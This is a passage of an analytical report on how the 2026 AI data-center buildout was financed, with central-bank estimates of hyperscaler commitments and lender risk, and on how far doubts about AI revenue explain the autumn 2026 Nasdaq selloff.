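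Van Nieuwerburgh uses Hyperion as the main case in the Brookings study. The study estimates the cost of the whole American buildout from the cost of one campus and the list of projects companies have announced or begun. It also identifies who owns and lends to the projects, and traces the risk from the tenant to the lenders. On these estimates, companies would complete 183 gigawatts of American capacity by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later, which would take about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 through 2032. That total depends on companies finishing most of what they have planned, so it is better evidence of their ambitions than of what they will spend.

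Van Nieuwerburgh finds that special-purpose vehicles "transform rather than eliminate risk", a conclusion that doesn't depend on the study's $10.3 trillion figure. A hyperscaler's own debt can look low while the data centers it rents are heavily indebted, and repayment of that debt depends on a few tenants and on buildings whose future value no one knows. AI labs depend on the same arrangement when they use computing capacity that a hyperscaler has leased, because lenders rely on the hyperscaler's credit, not the lab's.

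### What the Fed and the ECB counted

In November two central banks tried to add up such promises as they stood at the end of June. On November 13 the Fed reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together had more than $1 trillion of leases that had been signed but hadn't begun, plus more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees. Five days later the ECB reported more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies.

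The Fed didn't publish the amounts for each company. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) recalculated the total from the seven companies' filings and got a figure slightly higher than the Fed's chart appears to show.

| Kind of promise | Amount | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Leases signed but not begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329.1 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707.0 billion |
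| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51.4 billion |
| Total | $3.18 trillion | – |

Guarantees for other companies made up only about 4 percent of the $3 trillion, or 7 percent including the $105 billion guarantee that Nvidia signed for the Ohio campus in August. Nearly all the rest was for things the seven companies had agreed to rent or buy for themselves, so headlines that described the $3 trillion as hidden bets on weak companies were misleading.

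The ECB's extra trillion probably comes mostly from Anthropic, the one company that only the ECB included. Adding Anthropic's commitments, counted as either $630 billion or $895.4 billion, to the other central bank's $3.18 trillion gives $3.8 trillion or $4.1 trillion. Lichtenberg notes that the two central banks also used different methods, so the match with the ECB's total could be partly luck.

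Including Anthropic makes the ECB's total more complete, but it also counts some of the same computing twice. If Anthropic promises to rent $10 billion of computing from Google, and Google promises to buy $5 billion of chips to provide it, the total rises by $15 billion, even though Anthropic's payments would cover Google's bill if all went well. The Fed's total has a similar overlap, because it includes both the hyperscalers' chip orders and Nvidia's orders from the suppliers that make the chips.

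The Fed warns that its totals are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. A company that will pay $1 billion a year in rent for 15 years adds $15 billion to the Fed's total. At 6 percent interest, those payments are worth about $9.7 billion today, or $8.6 billion if they start two years later. On the same assumptions, $1.14 trillion of leases would equal roughly $650 billion to $750 billion of debt.

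The seven companies' recorded debt was around $800 billion. Fed governor Michael Barr said it would pass that level before the end of the year, while *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it had already done so by June. Either way, recording the leases today would nearly double the debt.

The $1.93 trillion of purchase contracts is less like debt. A company that borrows $10 billion must repay money it has already received, while one that orders $10 billion of chips will get the chips in return for its payment. Much of this spending is already in the companies' capital spending plans, so adding the contracts to those plans would count it twice. The contracts are still risky because the companies can't easily cancel them if their customers stop buying.

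All these figures are now out of date. Alphabet's purchase commitments had reached $924.4 billion by the end of September, $217 billion more than in June if the two counts cover the same things. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose by $111 billion over about the same period. Together, the two companies would have added more than $300 billion to the Fed's total in a single quarter. Leases have grown quickly too. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of leases not yet begun at the five largest hyperscalers at the end of 2025. The Fed's count six months later was $1.14 trillion. It also includes Nvidia and Broadcom, but they are unlikely to account for most of the increase.

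### Who would bear the losses

When a data center fails, its owners lose money first, then the riskier lenders, then the safer ones. Suppose one cost $10 billion, with $1.5 billion from its owners, $2.5 billion from riskier debt and $6 billion from safer debt. If the tenant fails and the data center sells for $7 billion, the safer lenders get their $6 billion back. The riskier lenders get the remaining $1 billion and lose $1.5 billion, and the owners lose their entire $1.5 billion.

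The owners' money is called the equity cushion because it takes the first loss. With a cushion of $3 billion, the lenders would have been owed $7 billion, and the same sale would have repaid them in full. A thin cushion gives the owners higher returns when things go well, because they earn the profit on less of their own money, but a much smaller fall in value is then enough to cause lenders a loss. The cushion matters more for an AI campus than for an ordinary office building because the campus consists mostly of chips, which lose value quickly.

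A residual value guarantee from a solvent technology company would shift the lenders' loss to that company. The Fed says the largest technology companies "may absorb losses" through such connections. If earnings disappoint, the ECB expects the debt to appear gradually on the companies' balance sheets and their credit ratings to worsen.

Where no strong company has given a guarantee, the losses would fall first on the owners and then on holders of the riskier debt. Among those holders, the Fed names life insurers, private-debt funds, business development companies and high-yield bond funds, which lend to companies with weak credit. Business development companies are funds, often open to ordinary savers, that lend to small and medium-sized businesses. Some of the losses would therefore eventually reach retirement savings and insurance policies.

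The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure. This is the total they could in principle lose, not an expected loss, and it includes loans to borrowers as different as Microsoft, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and electricity companies. The Fed called the banking system sound and resilient, and its yearly stress test covers these exposures. Banks that lend to private credit funds also have some protection, because the funds' own investors lose money first.

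Losses could spread through falling asset prices as well as defaults. In the ECB's simulated shock to private credit, the larger losses came as investors marked down other loans, risky bonds and shares, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. An insurer could therefore lose money even if it had never lent to a data center.

Barr thinks the complexity could make a selloff worse, because "it is hard to know where risk resides". An investor who can't tell which fund holds a failed project's debt has a reason to sell all of them. The ECB also describes AI financing as opaque.

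### Long leases and the loans due from 2027 to 2029

Lenders answer that they don't need to guess about AI, because their tenants have signed for decades. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026) collects their terms from Reuters:

| Firm | Usual length of lease | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl | 15 to 20 years | Rent rises every year |
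| Ares | 12 to 15 years | Rent rises with inflation; tenant can't end the lease early |
| Blackstone | 15 to 20 years for most of its data centers | 96 percent of counterparties are investment grade |

This is a good answer to the fear that rents will fall. If a glut of computing halves market rents in 2029, Microsoft will still owe an Ares fund the rent it agreed to in 2026. Blackstone also puts the average market value of its counterparties at $2.5 trillion, so it deals mostly with the largest technology companies, which would stop paying only if they were in severe financial trouble.

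The leases protect landlords by moving the risk to tenants. The rents are part of the Fed's $1 trillion, and if demand falls short, Microsoft and its shareholders will bear the loss instead of the landlord. The protection also depends on the tenant's ability to pay. A 20-year lease with OpenAI is much weaker than one with Microsoft, which is why OpenAI's landlord in Ohio needed Nvidia's guarantee. Most leases of this kind cover buildings and power. Chips wear out or lose their value much sooner, so a lender who has financed chips can't count on a tenant wanting them for 15 years.

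In research published on October 27, Moody's raised concerns about the period before rent payments begin. It pointed to the large volume of loans, in AI and other sectors, that come due from 2027 through 2029, and warned of delays in construction and power supply.

A developer typically builds with a short-term loan and replaces it with longer-term debt once the tenant has moved in. Suppose a developer borrows $2 billion at 8 percent, due in 2028, but the electricity arrives a year late. The building is finished but the tenant doesn't yet owe rent, so the developer has to find another $160 million for interest. It must also persuade a lender to refinance the loan while it has no income. A 20-year lease helps with refinancing, but it provides no cash for interest until rent begins. Moody's wants lenders to check whether a data center is running and earning cash, since a completed building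 may still lack power or paying users.

Borrowing may also have become more expensive for the developer. The building for a 200-megawatt campus costs about $2.2 billion, and rent of about $260 million a year would repay that over 20 years with a 10 percent return. If the developer borrowed 85 percent of the cost and had to refinance at a rate two percentage points higher, it would pay about $37 million more in interest in the first year, or about a seventh of the rent. It couldn't raise the rent to cover this, because the rent is fixed by the same long lease that protects it from a falling market.

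### What lenders charge

A spread is the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe government bond of the same length. If the government pays 5 percent and a company pays 6, the spread is one percentage point. When lenders get nervous about a company, its spread usually rises before the company has any trouble paying.

The corporate bond market as a whole was calm up to late October. According to Yicai, the Fed found that spreads were still below their long-run median, having changed little for investment-grade companies and risen slightly for weaker ones. Spreads on hyperscalers' bonds had widened, but Lagarde saw only small and temporary effects on similar companies. Lenders evidently wanted more interest from AI borrowers in particular.

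The Fed's evidence stops on October 28, and the ECB published its evidence on November 18, in the middle of the worst week for shares. Neither shows how far hyperscalers' spreads moved while the Nasdaq was losing 10 percent, so it is too early to conclude from share prices that lenders also lost confidence. Shareholders and lenders can react very differently, because disappointing profits hurt Alphabet's shareholders even if the company can still pay its bondholders in full.

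Private credit showed more strain before the selloff reached its worst. Prices of business development companies had fallen, investors were taking out more money than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. Such limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans quickly, but withdrawals still leave it with less to lend. These lenders buy the riskier debt that special-purpose vehicles sell, so a developer with a weak tenant will probably have trouble borrowing long before Microsoft does.

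Higher rates alone add little to the revenue a large project needs. If everyone who financed the $41 billion campus in the earlier example wanted an annual return of 11 percent instead of 10, its required revenue would rise from about $9.4 billion to $9.7 billion, or 3 percent. Shortening the life of its chips from five years to three would raise required revenue by more than ten times as much. The serious danger is that lenders will stop lending altogether to borrowers who need to refinance.

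### How much outside money the plans still need

The hyperscalers' future borrowing depends on how fast their cash from operations grows compared with their spending. The table assumes that the five companies' operations bring in $750 billion in 2026, a little less than they spend. It shows how much they would have to raise from outside from 2027 through 2030 if they spent $1 trillion a year, as in Ma's projection, or $1.2 trillion a year, the level Goldman Sachs expects for 2027.

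| Yearly growth in operating cash flow | Spending $1 trillion a year | Spending $1.2 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about $610 billion | about $1.4 trillion |
| 15% | about $150 billion | about $600 billion |
| 25% | about $60 billion | about $290 billion |

Even $1.4 trillion over four years is only $350 billion a year, about half of what companies borrowed for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026. The table somewhat overstates the cash available for this spending, because dividends, share buybacks and bond repayments come out of the same cash. But if spending levels off, the five companies together can probably finance it. Oracle, which earns far less than the others, could still have difficulty.

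Goldman Sachs expects spending to rise by half in 2027. If it keeps rising that fast every year, no plausible growth in cash from operations will keep up. Spending would reach $1.8 trillion in 2028, while cash from operations, growing at 25 percent a year, would reach about $1.2 trillion. The companies would have to raise about $600 billion that year, while developers were trying to replace the loans that worry Moody's.

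## How much of the selloff the revenue question explains

Doubts about AI revenue were public long before November, so they can't by themselves explain why investors sold when they did. Four other events gave investors reasons to sell: Democrats won the midterm election, long-term interest rates rose above 5 percent, Jensen Huang left Nvidia, and Anthropic sold shares to the public. The Nasdaq fell about 4,980 points from its October 6 record to November 20. The table divides that loss by period.

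| Period (2026) | Change in the Nasdaq | Share of the total fall (rounded) | New events |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 to 30 | −2,160 points | 43% | High inflation figure, third-quarter results |
| October 30 to November 5 | −1,120 points | 23% | Midterm election |
| November 5 to 13 | +820 points | −16% | Huang's resignation |
| November 13 to 20 | −2,520 points | 51% | Nvidia's results, Anthropic's listing |

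The October 30 close comes from Associated Press' *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026) and the November 20 close from 凤凰网. About 43 percent of the fall came before the election, before Nvidia's crisis became public and before anyone could trade Anthropic's shares. Investors may have anticipated some of this, since polls pointed to the election result and Anthropic had published its prospectus on October 26. But interest rates and doubts about spending are the simplest explanations for October's losses.

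### The falls before the election

Investors had already sold AI shares in the summer over concerns about spending. On June 22 Amazon and Alphabet each fell about 5 percent, and the next day Nvidia, Micron, Broadcom and Lam Research led the market lower. The Associated Press's *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026) linked the selling to doubts that AI could earn enough to justify the hyperscalers' spending.

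By July 29 the Nasdaq was 10 percent below its June peak. Subhani reports that investors worried that spending was growing faster than earnings, but describes two other causes. Large investors, including hedge funds, cut their technology holdings at an unprecedented pace in the last week of July. On July 27 shares of the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT rose nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading, and shareholders in competitors such as Micron sold in response.

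Shares of Amazon and Microsoft then rose on strong results, while SpaceX's fell after it reported more than $18 billion of capital spending in one quarter. Investors evidently accepted heavy spending from companies whose profits were growing.

AI shares fell 10 percent in July, when Huang was still running Nvidia and the election was three months away, so a drop of that size could happen without his departure or the election. The July drop is weaker evidence against large share listings as a cause of the November selloff, because SpaceX had gone public only weeks earlier.

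The clearest case of investors selling over AI spending came on October 29 and 30. Alphabet fell more than 12 percent on October 29, its worst day ever, after reporting that it had burned more cash in the summer than in the spring. Amazon fell 1.4 percent the next day, after reporting free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion over twelve months. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments, told clients that AI investing was entering "the 'show me' phase".

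Even on those two days, stocks fell partly for other reasons. Alphabet's search revenue had disappointed investors, and Intel fell 28.6 percent on October 30 after a weak profit forecast that it blamed partly on the personal-computer market. Nearly as many S&P 500 companies rose that day as fell, so investors weren't selling everything.

### Which shares fell

Each cause should hurt different companies. Limits on data centers would hurt suppliers most and might help hyperscalers by saving them cash. Doubts about AI revenue should hurt hyperscalers too, because they have already paid for the chips. Higher interest rates should lower nearly all share prices, and those of fast-growing companies the most.

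The table compares the main days, using figures from Gioino, Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) and ABC News' *From high-flying AI stocks to tariff-hit alcohol companies* (2026). The sector figures come from three 24/7 Wall St. reports: *US stocks fell sharply as Technology led losses* (2026), *US stocks are sharply lower; Technology leads the decline* (2026) and *US stocks closed higher; Technology leads, Energy lags* (2026).

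| Date (2026) | Chipmakers | Hyperscalers | Power and cooling suppliers | Companies outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 29–30 | Nvidia −4.2%, Intel −28.6% | Alphabet −12%, Amazon −1.4% | – | Household staples +1.4%, energy +1.9% |
| November 4 | Nvidia −3% | Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose | Vistra −14%, Vertiv −13% | Hospitals rose, defense and oil fell (whole week) |
| November 5 | Nvidia −9.3%, AMD −17.3% | Did better than suppliers (whole week) | GE Vernova −7.5% | Most fell by the close |
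| November 20 | Nvidia −14% | Fell | – | Household staples +0.7%, health care −0.1% |
| November 23 | Technology sector +9.0% | – | – | Household staples −0.1%, energy −1.1% |

The pattern on November 4 fits limits on data centers, and the pattern on October 29 and 30 fits doubts about spending. November 5 is harder to classify because chipmakers and power suppliers fell heavily, as they would under either explanation.

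### The election and limits on data centers

The Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. Voters also passed most of the 41 ballot measures about slowing data center construction, Gioino reports. Compton (2026) connects the November 5 rout to these results in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*.

The election clearly moved prices. Shares of several big defense contractors fell between 4 and 12 percent that week because investors expected Democrats to push for an end to the war with Iran. Hospital shares rose on hopes of more government funding. Investors were evidently repricing many industries for the new Congress, very likely including data centers.

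The timing fits the election explanation less well. Investors knew the main election results on November 4, when the S&P 500 rose 1.6 percent, but the Nasdaq's big fall came a day later. In between, South Korea's Kospi fell more than 5 percent, and weak results from technology companies hurt Qualcomm and Arm. The election could still have contributed, since investors may need more than a day to work out what dozens of local measures mean for Nvidia's sales.

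By November 13 the Nasdaq had regained 58 percent of what it lost on November 5, although the ballot measures still stood. The election also can't explain the market moves in June, July or most of October. It probably caused much of the fall in Vistra and Vertiv shares, and a smaller part of the broader market's fall.

### Interest rates

Higher interest rates can lower a company's share price even if nobody changes their forecast of its revenue. Suppose a company's cash flow grows at a rate of *g* a year and investors require a return of *r*. The cash flow that arrives in year *t* is worth next year's cash flow × (1 + g)^(t−1) / (1 + r)^t today. If *r* is greater than *g*, adding up every future year gives:

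value = next year's cash flow / (r − g)

If a company will bring in $3 billion next year and *g* is 5 percent, it is worth $100 billion when investors require an 8 percent return. When they require 9 percent, it is worth $75 billion, a quarter less, with no change in expected revenue. With the same change in required return, a company growing at 1 percent a year would lose only an eighth of its value.

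The effect is much larger than it is for a data center. In the earlier example of a $41 billion campus, a one-point increase in the required return raised required revenue by only 3 percent, because the owner has to recover most of the cost within about five years. Most of a growing company's value comes from profits decades away, and higher rates reduce the present value of those profits much more. The formula exaggerates the effect somewhat, since no company grows at 5 percent forever.

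Interest rates are a good explanation for part of October's fall in share prices. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose above 5.30 percent that month, and on October 14 shares fell after the high inflation figure. But the ten-year yield fell rather than rose on two of the worst days for shares, from 4.98 to 4.93 percent on October 30 and from 4.90 to 4.84 percent on November 5. Investors may have bought government bonds for safety, which lowers yields, so interest rates could still have mattered over the whole autumn.

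Interest rates alone also don't explain the differences between sectors. By the formula, a rise in rates that took 7.3 percent off the value of a company growing at 5 percent would take about 3 percent off one growing at 1 percent. On November 20, technology shares fell 7.3 percent, but shares of household staples makers rose 0.7 percent.

It is hard to blame the selling from Monday, November 16, to Thursday mainly on doubts about AI revenue. Over those four days the Dow lost about 6.2 percent, while the Nasdaq, which has more AI companies, lost about 5 percent, judging from the weekly and Friday figures in 凤凰网. On Tuesday, financial companies, utilities and real estate fell the most, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Financials lag most while Energy holds up best* (2026). Utilities and real estate often fall when borrowing costs rise. On Wednesday, technology shares rose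 slightly while energy shares fell 3.3 percent.

Interest rates also affect AI shares because they change the cost of financing data centers. If developers can't afford to borrow, they build less, and Nvidia sells fewer chips even if customers want the computing. The Associated Press reported that this worry had moved AI shares for months, so some of the selling over interest rates was also over AI spending.

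### Huang's departure and return

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 amid a personal scandal that had become public a few days earlier. Nvidia's shares had already been falling for a month. The company had lost nearly $1.4 trillion of market value by November 5, more than half of the $2.6 trillion it would lose by November 20.

The crisis didn't immediately spread to the wider market. The week of the resignation was the Nasdaq's best since August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks are mixed as Technology lags and Consumer Staples leads* (2026). On November 13 technology shares fell 2 percent, but communication companies, a group that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 1.1 percent.

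On November 20 Nvidia fell 14 percent, to $125.53. That put its ratio of price to current profit near 12 and its market value near $3 trillion, below the earlier estimate of about $3.5 trillion. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, writes that Reuters reported that day that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Bomey also mentions pressure in Congress for tighter controls on chip exports. Both would worry Nvidia's shareholders regardless of who ran the company.

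The best evidence that the crisis mattered is the market's rebound when it ended. The board reinstated Huang on Monday, November 23, and the Nasdaq rose about 6 percent, slightly more than it had lost on Friday. It fell about 1.5 percent the next day as Nvidia lost some of its gains. Over the two days the index recovered about 1,000 points, or a fifth of its fall since October 6.

If Huang's return caused the whole recovery, his absence accounted for roughly a fifth of the fall. That estimate could be too high, because share prices often bounce after a steep drop, or too low, because the accounting investigation continued after he returned.

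A second calculation gives a similar answer. Nvidia lost about $1.2 trillion of market value between November 5 and November 20, which is 15 percent of the roughly $8 trillion that the S&P 500 lost from its October high. Even if the crisis caused all of Nvidia's losses after November 5, other companies accounted for most of the decline. Croucher likewise argues that one company's crisis can't explain a market-wide fall.

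### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its offering. They began trading around midday on November 19 and soon reached $115.10. They closed the next day at $88.91, which put the company's fully diluted market value about $470 billion below its high. By November 24 the shares had fallen below $83, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks are lower as Technology lags while Health Care leads* (2026).

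The listing could have hurt other AI shares by showing what investors would pay for a leading AI lab. Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at Nationwide, told Bomey that the listing became "a sentiment inflection point" as the shares fell. The timing fits, since half of the Nasdaq's loss that week came on November 20, Anthropic's first full day of trading. But Nvidia's accounting news came the same day, and investors can't have been reacting to Anthropic's share price before November 19.

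The listing's effect is hard to separate from the revenue question. The $83 price was based on Anthropic having hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue by 2030. If investors sold because they no longer believed that, then doubt about AI revenue caused the selling, and the listing only triggered it.

The listing may also have absorbed money that would otherwise have bought other shares. CadNews' *Wall Street Review* reports that analysts mentioned "liquidity pressures" that week, without connecting them to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks are mixed as Technology leads and Consumer Staples lags* (2026) reports that technology shares were up 1.2 percent on the morning of November 19, while shares in makers of household staples were down 1.5 percent. Some investors may have been selling safer shares to buy AI ones.

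This is a weak explanation for the whole fall. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion that week. If investors had sold $100 billion of other shares to buy Anthropic's, each dollar of selling would have had to remove more than $40 of market value to account for the whole loss. Selling can lower market value by more than the sum sold, but this would be a very large effect for such heavily traded companies.

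### The worries investors already had

The Federal Reserve surveyed 23 people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms in September and October. Lichtenberg reports that 87 percent named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May. The next most common answer, at 52 percent, was a broad fall in risky assets.

The Fed finished the survey before the election, Huang's resignation and Anthropic's listing, so concern about AI had spread among professionals before any of them. Investment managers expressed similar concern to Burton a few days before the vote. Omar Aguilar, who runs Schwab Asset Management, said that some technology companies were already reducing their capital spending.

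The survey's 87 percent represents only 20 of 23 respondents, so one different answer would move the result by more than four points. The figure also combines every worry about AI, so someone who feared cyberattacks or complicated financing counts the same as someone who thought AI shares were too expensive. And the Nasdaq reached its record in October, during the survey, so investors as a group were still paying high prices despite these worries. The survey suggests investors were nervous, but it can't show what made them sell in November.

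### Why prices can't divide the blame

The formula for interest rates also shows why a price move doesn't reveal its cause. In the earlier example, raising *r* from 8 to 9 percent lowered the company's value from $100 billion to $75 billion. Lowering *g* from 5 to 4 percent while *r* stays at 8 has the same effect. An investor who sees the price drop by a quarter can't tell whether others want a higher return or expect slower growth.

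Investors can also require a higher return when bond yields don't rise, because they want more compensation for risk. The VIX, which measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing, jumped 26 percent on November 20, though Nvidia had raised its sales forecast that week. So investors either wanted more compensation for risk or doubted profits beyond the next year or two, the period company forecasts cover.

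If *r* rises to 9 percent and *g* falls to 4 percent, the company's value falls by $40 billion to $60 billion. Counting the higher return first attributes $25 billion of the loss to interest rates and $15 billion to slower growth, while counting slower growth first reverses the amounts. Neither order is more correct, so even complete information wouldn't determine exactly how much of the loss each cause explains.

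The causes also affected one another. Richard Saperstein told reporters on November 20 that AI shares were repricing because of slower data center construction, fewer sources of funding and weak growth in technology profits. Limits on building could contribute to the slower construction, and high interest rates could contribute to both the slower construction and the reduced funding. Investors had also paid prices that assumed years of fast growth, so any bad news cost them more than it would have if the shares had been cheaper.

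Based on the timing, a reasonable rough estimate is that doubts about AI revenue and spending caused between a fifth and a half of the selloff. The share is about a fifth if those doubts caused half of October's fall and interest rates and Intel caused the other half. It is about half if the doubts caused all of October's fall and a little of November's. Someone who thinks October's fall was mostly about interest rates could defend a lower figure.
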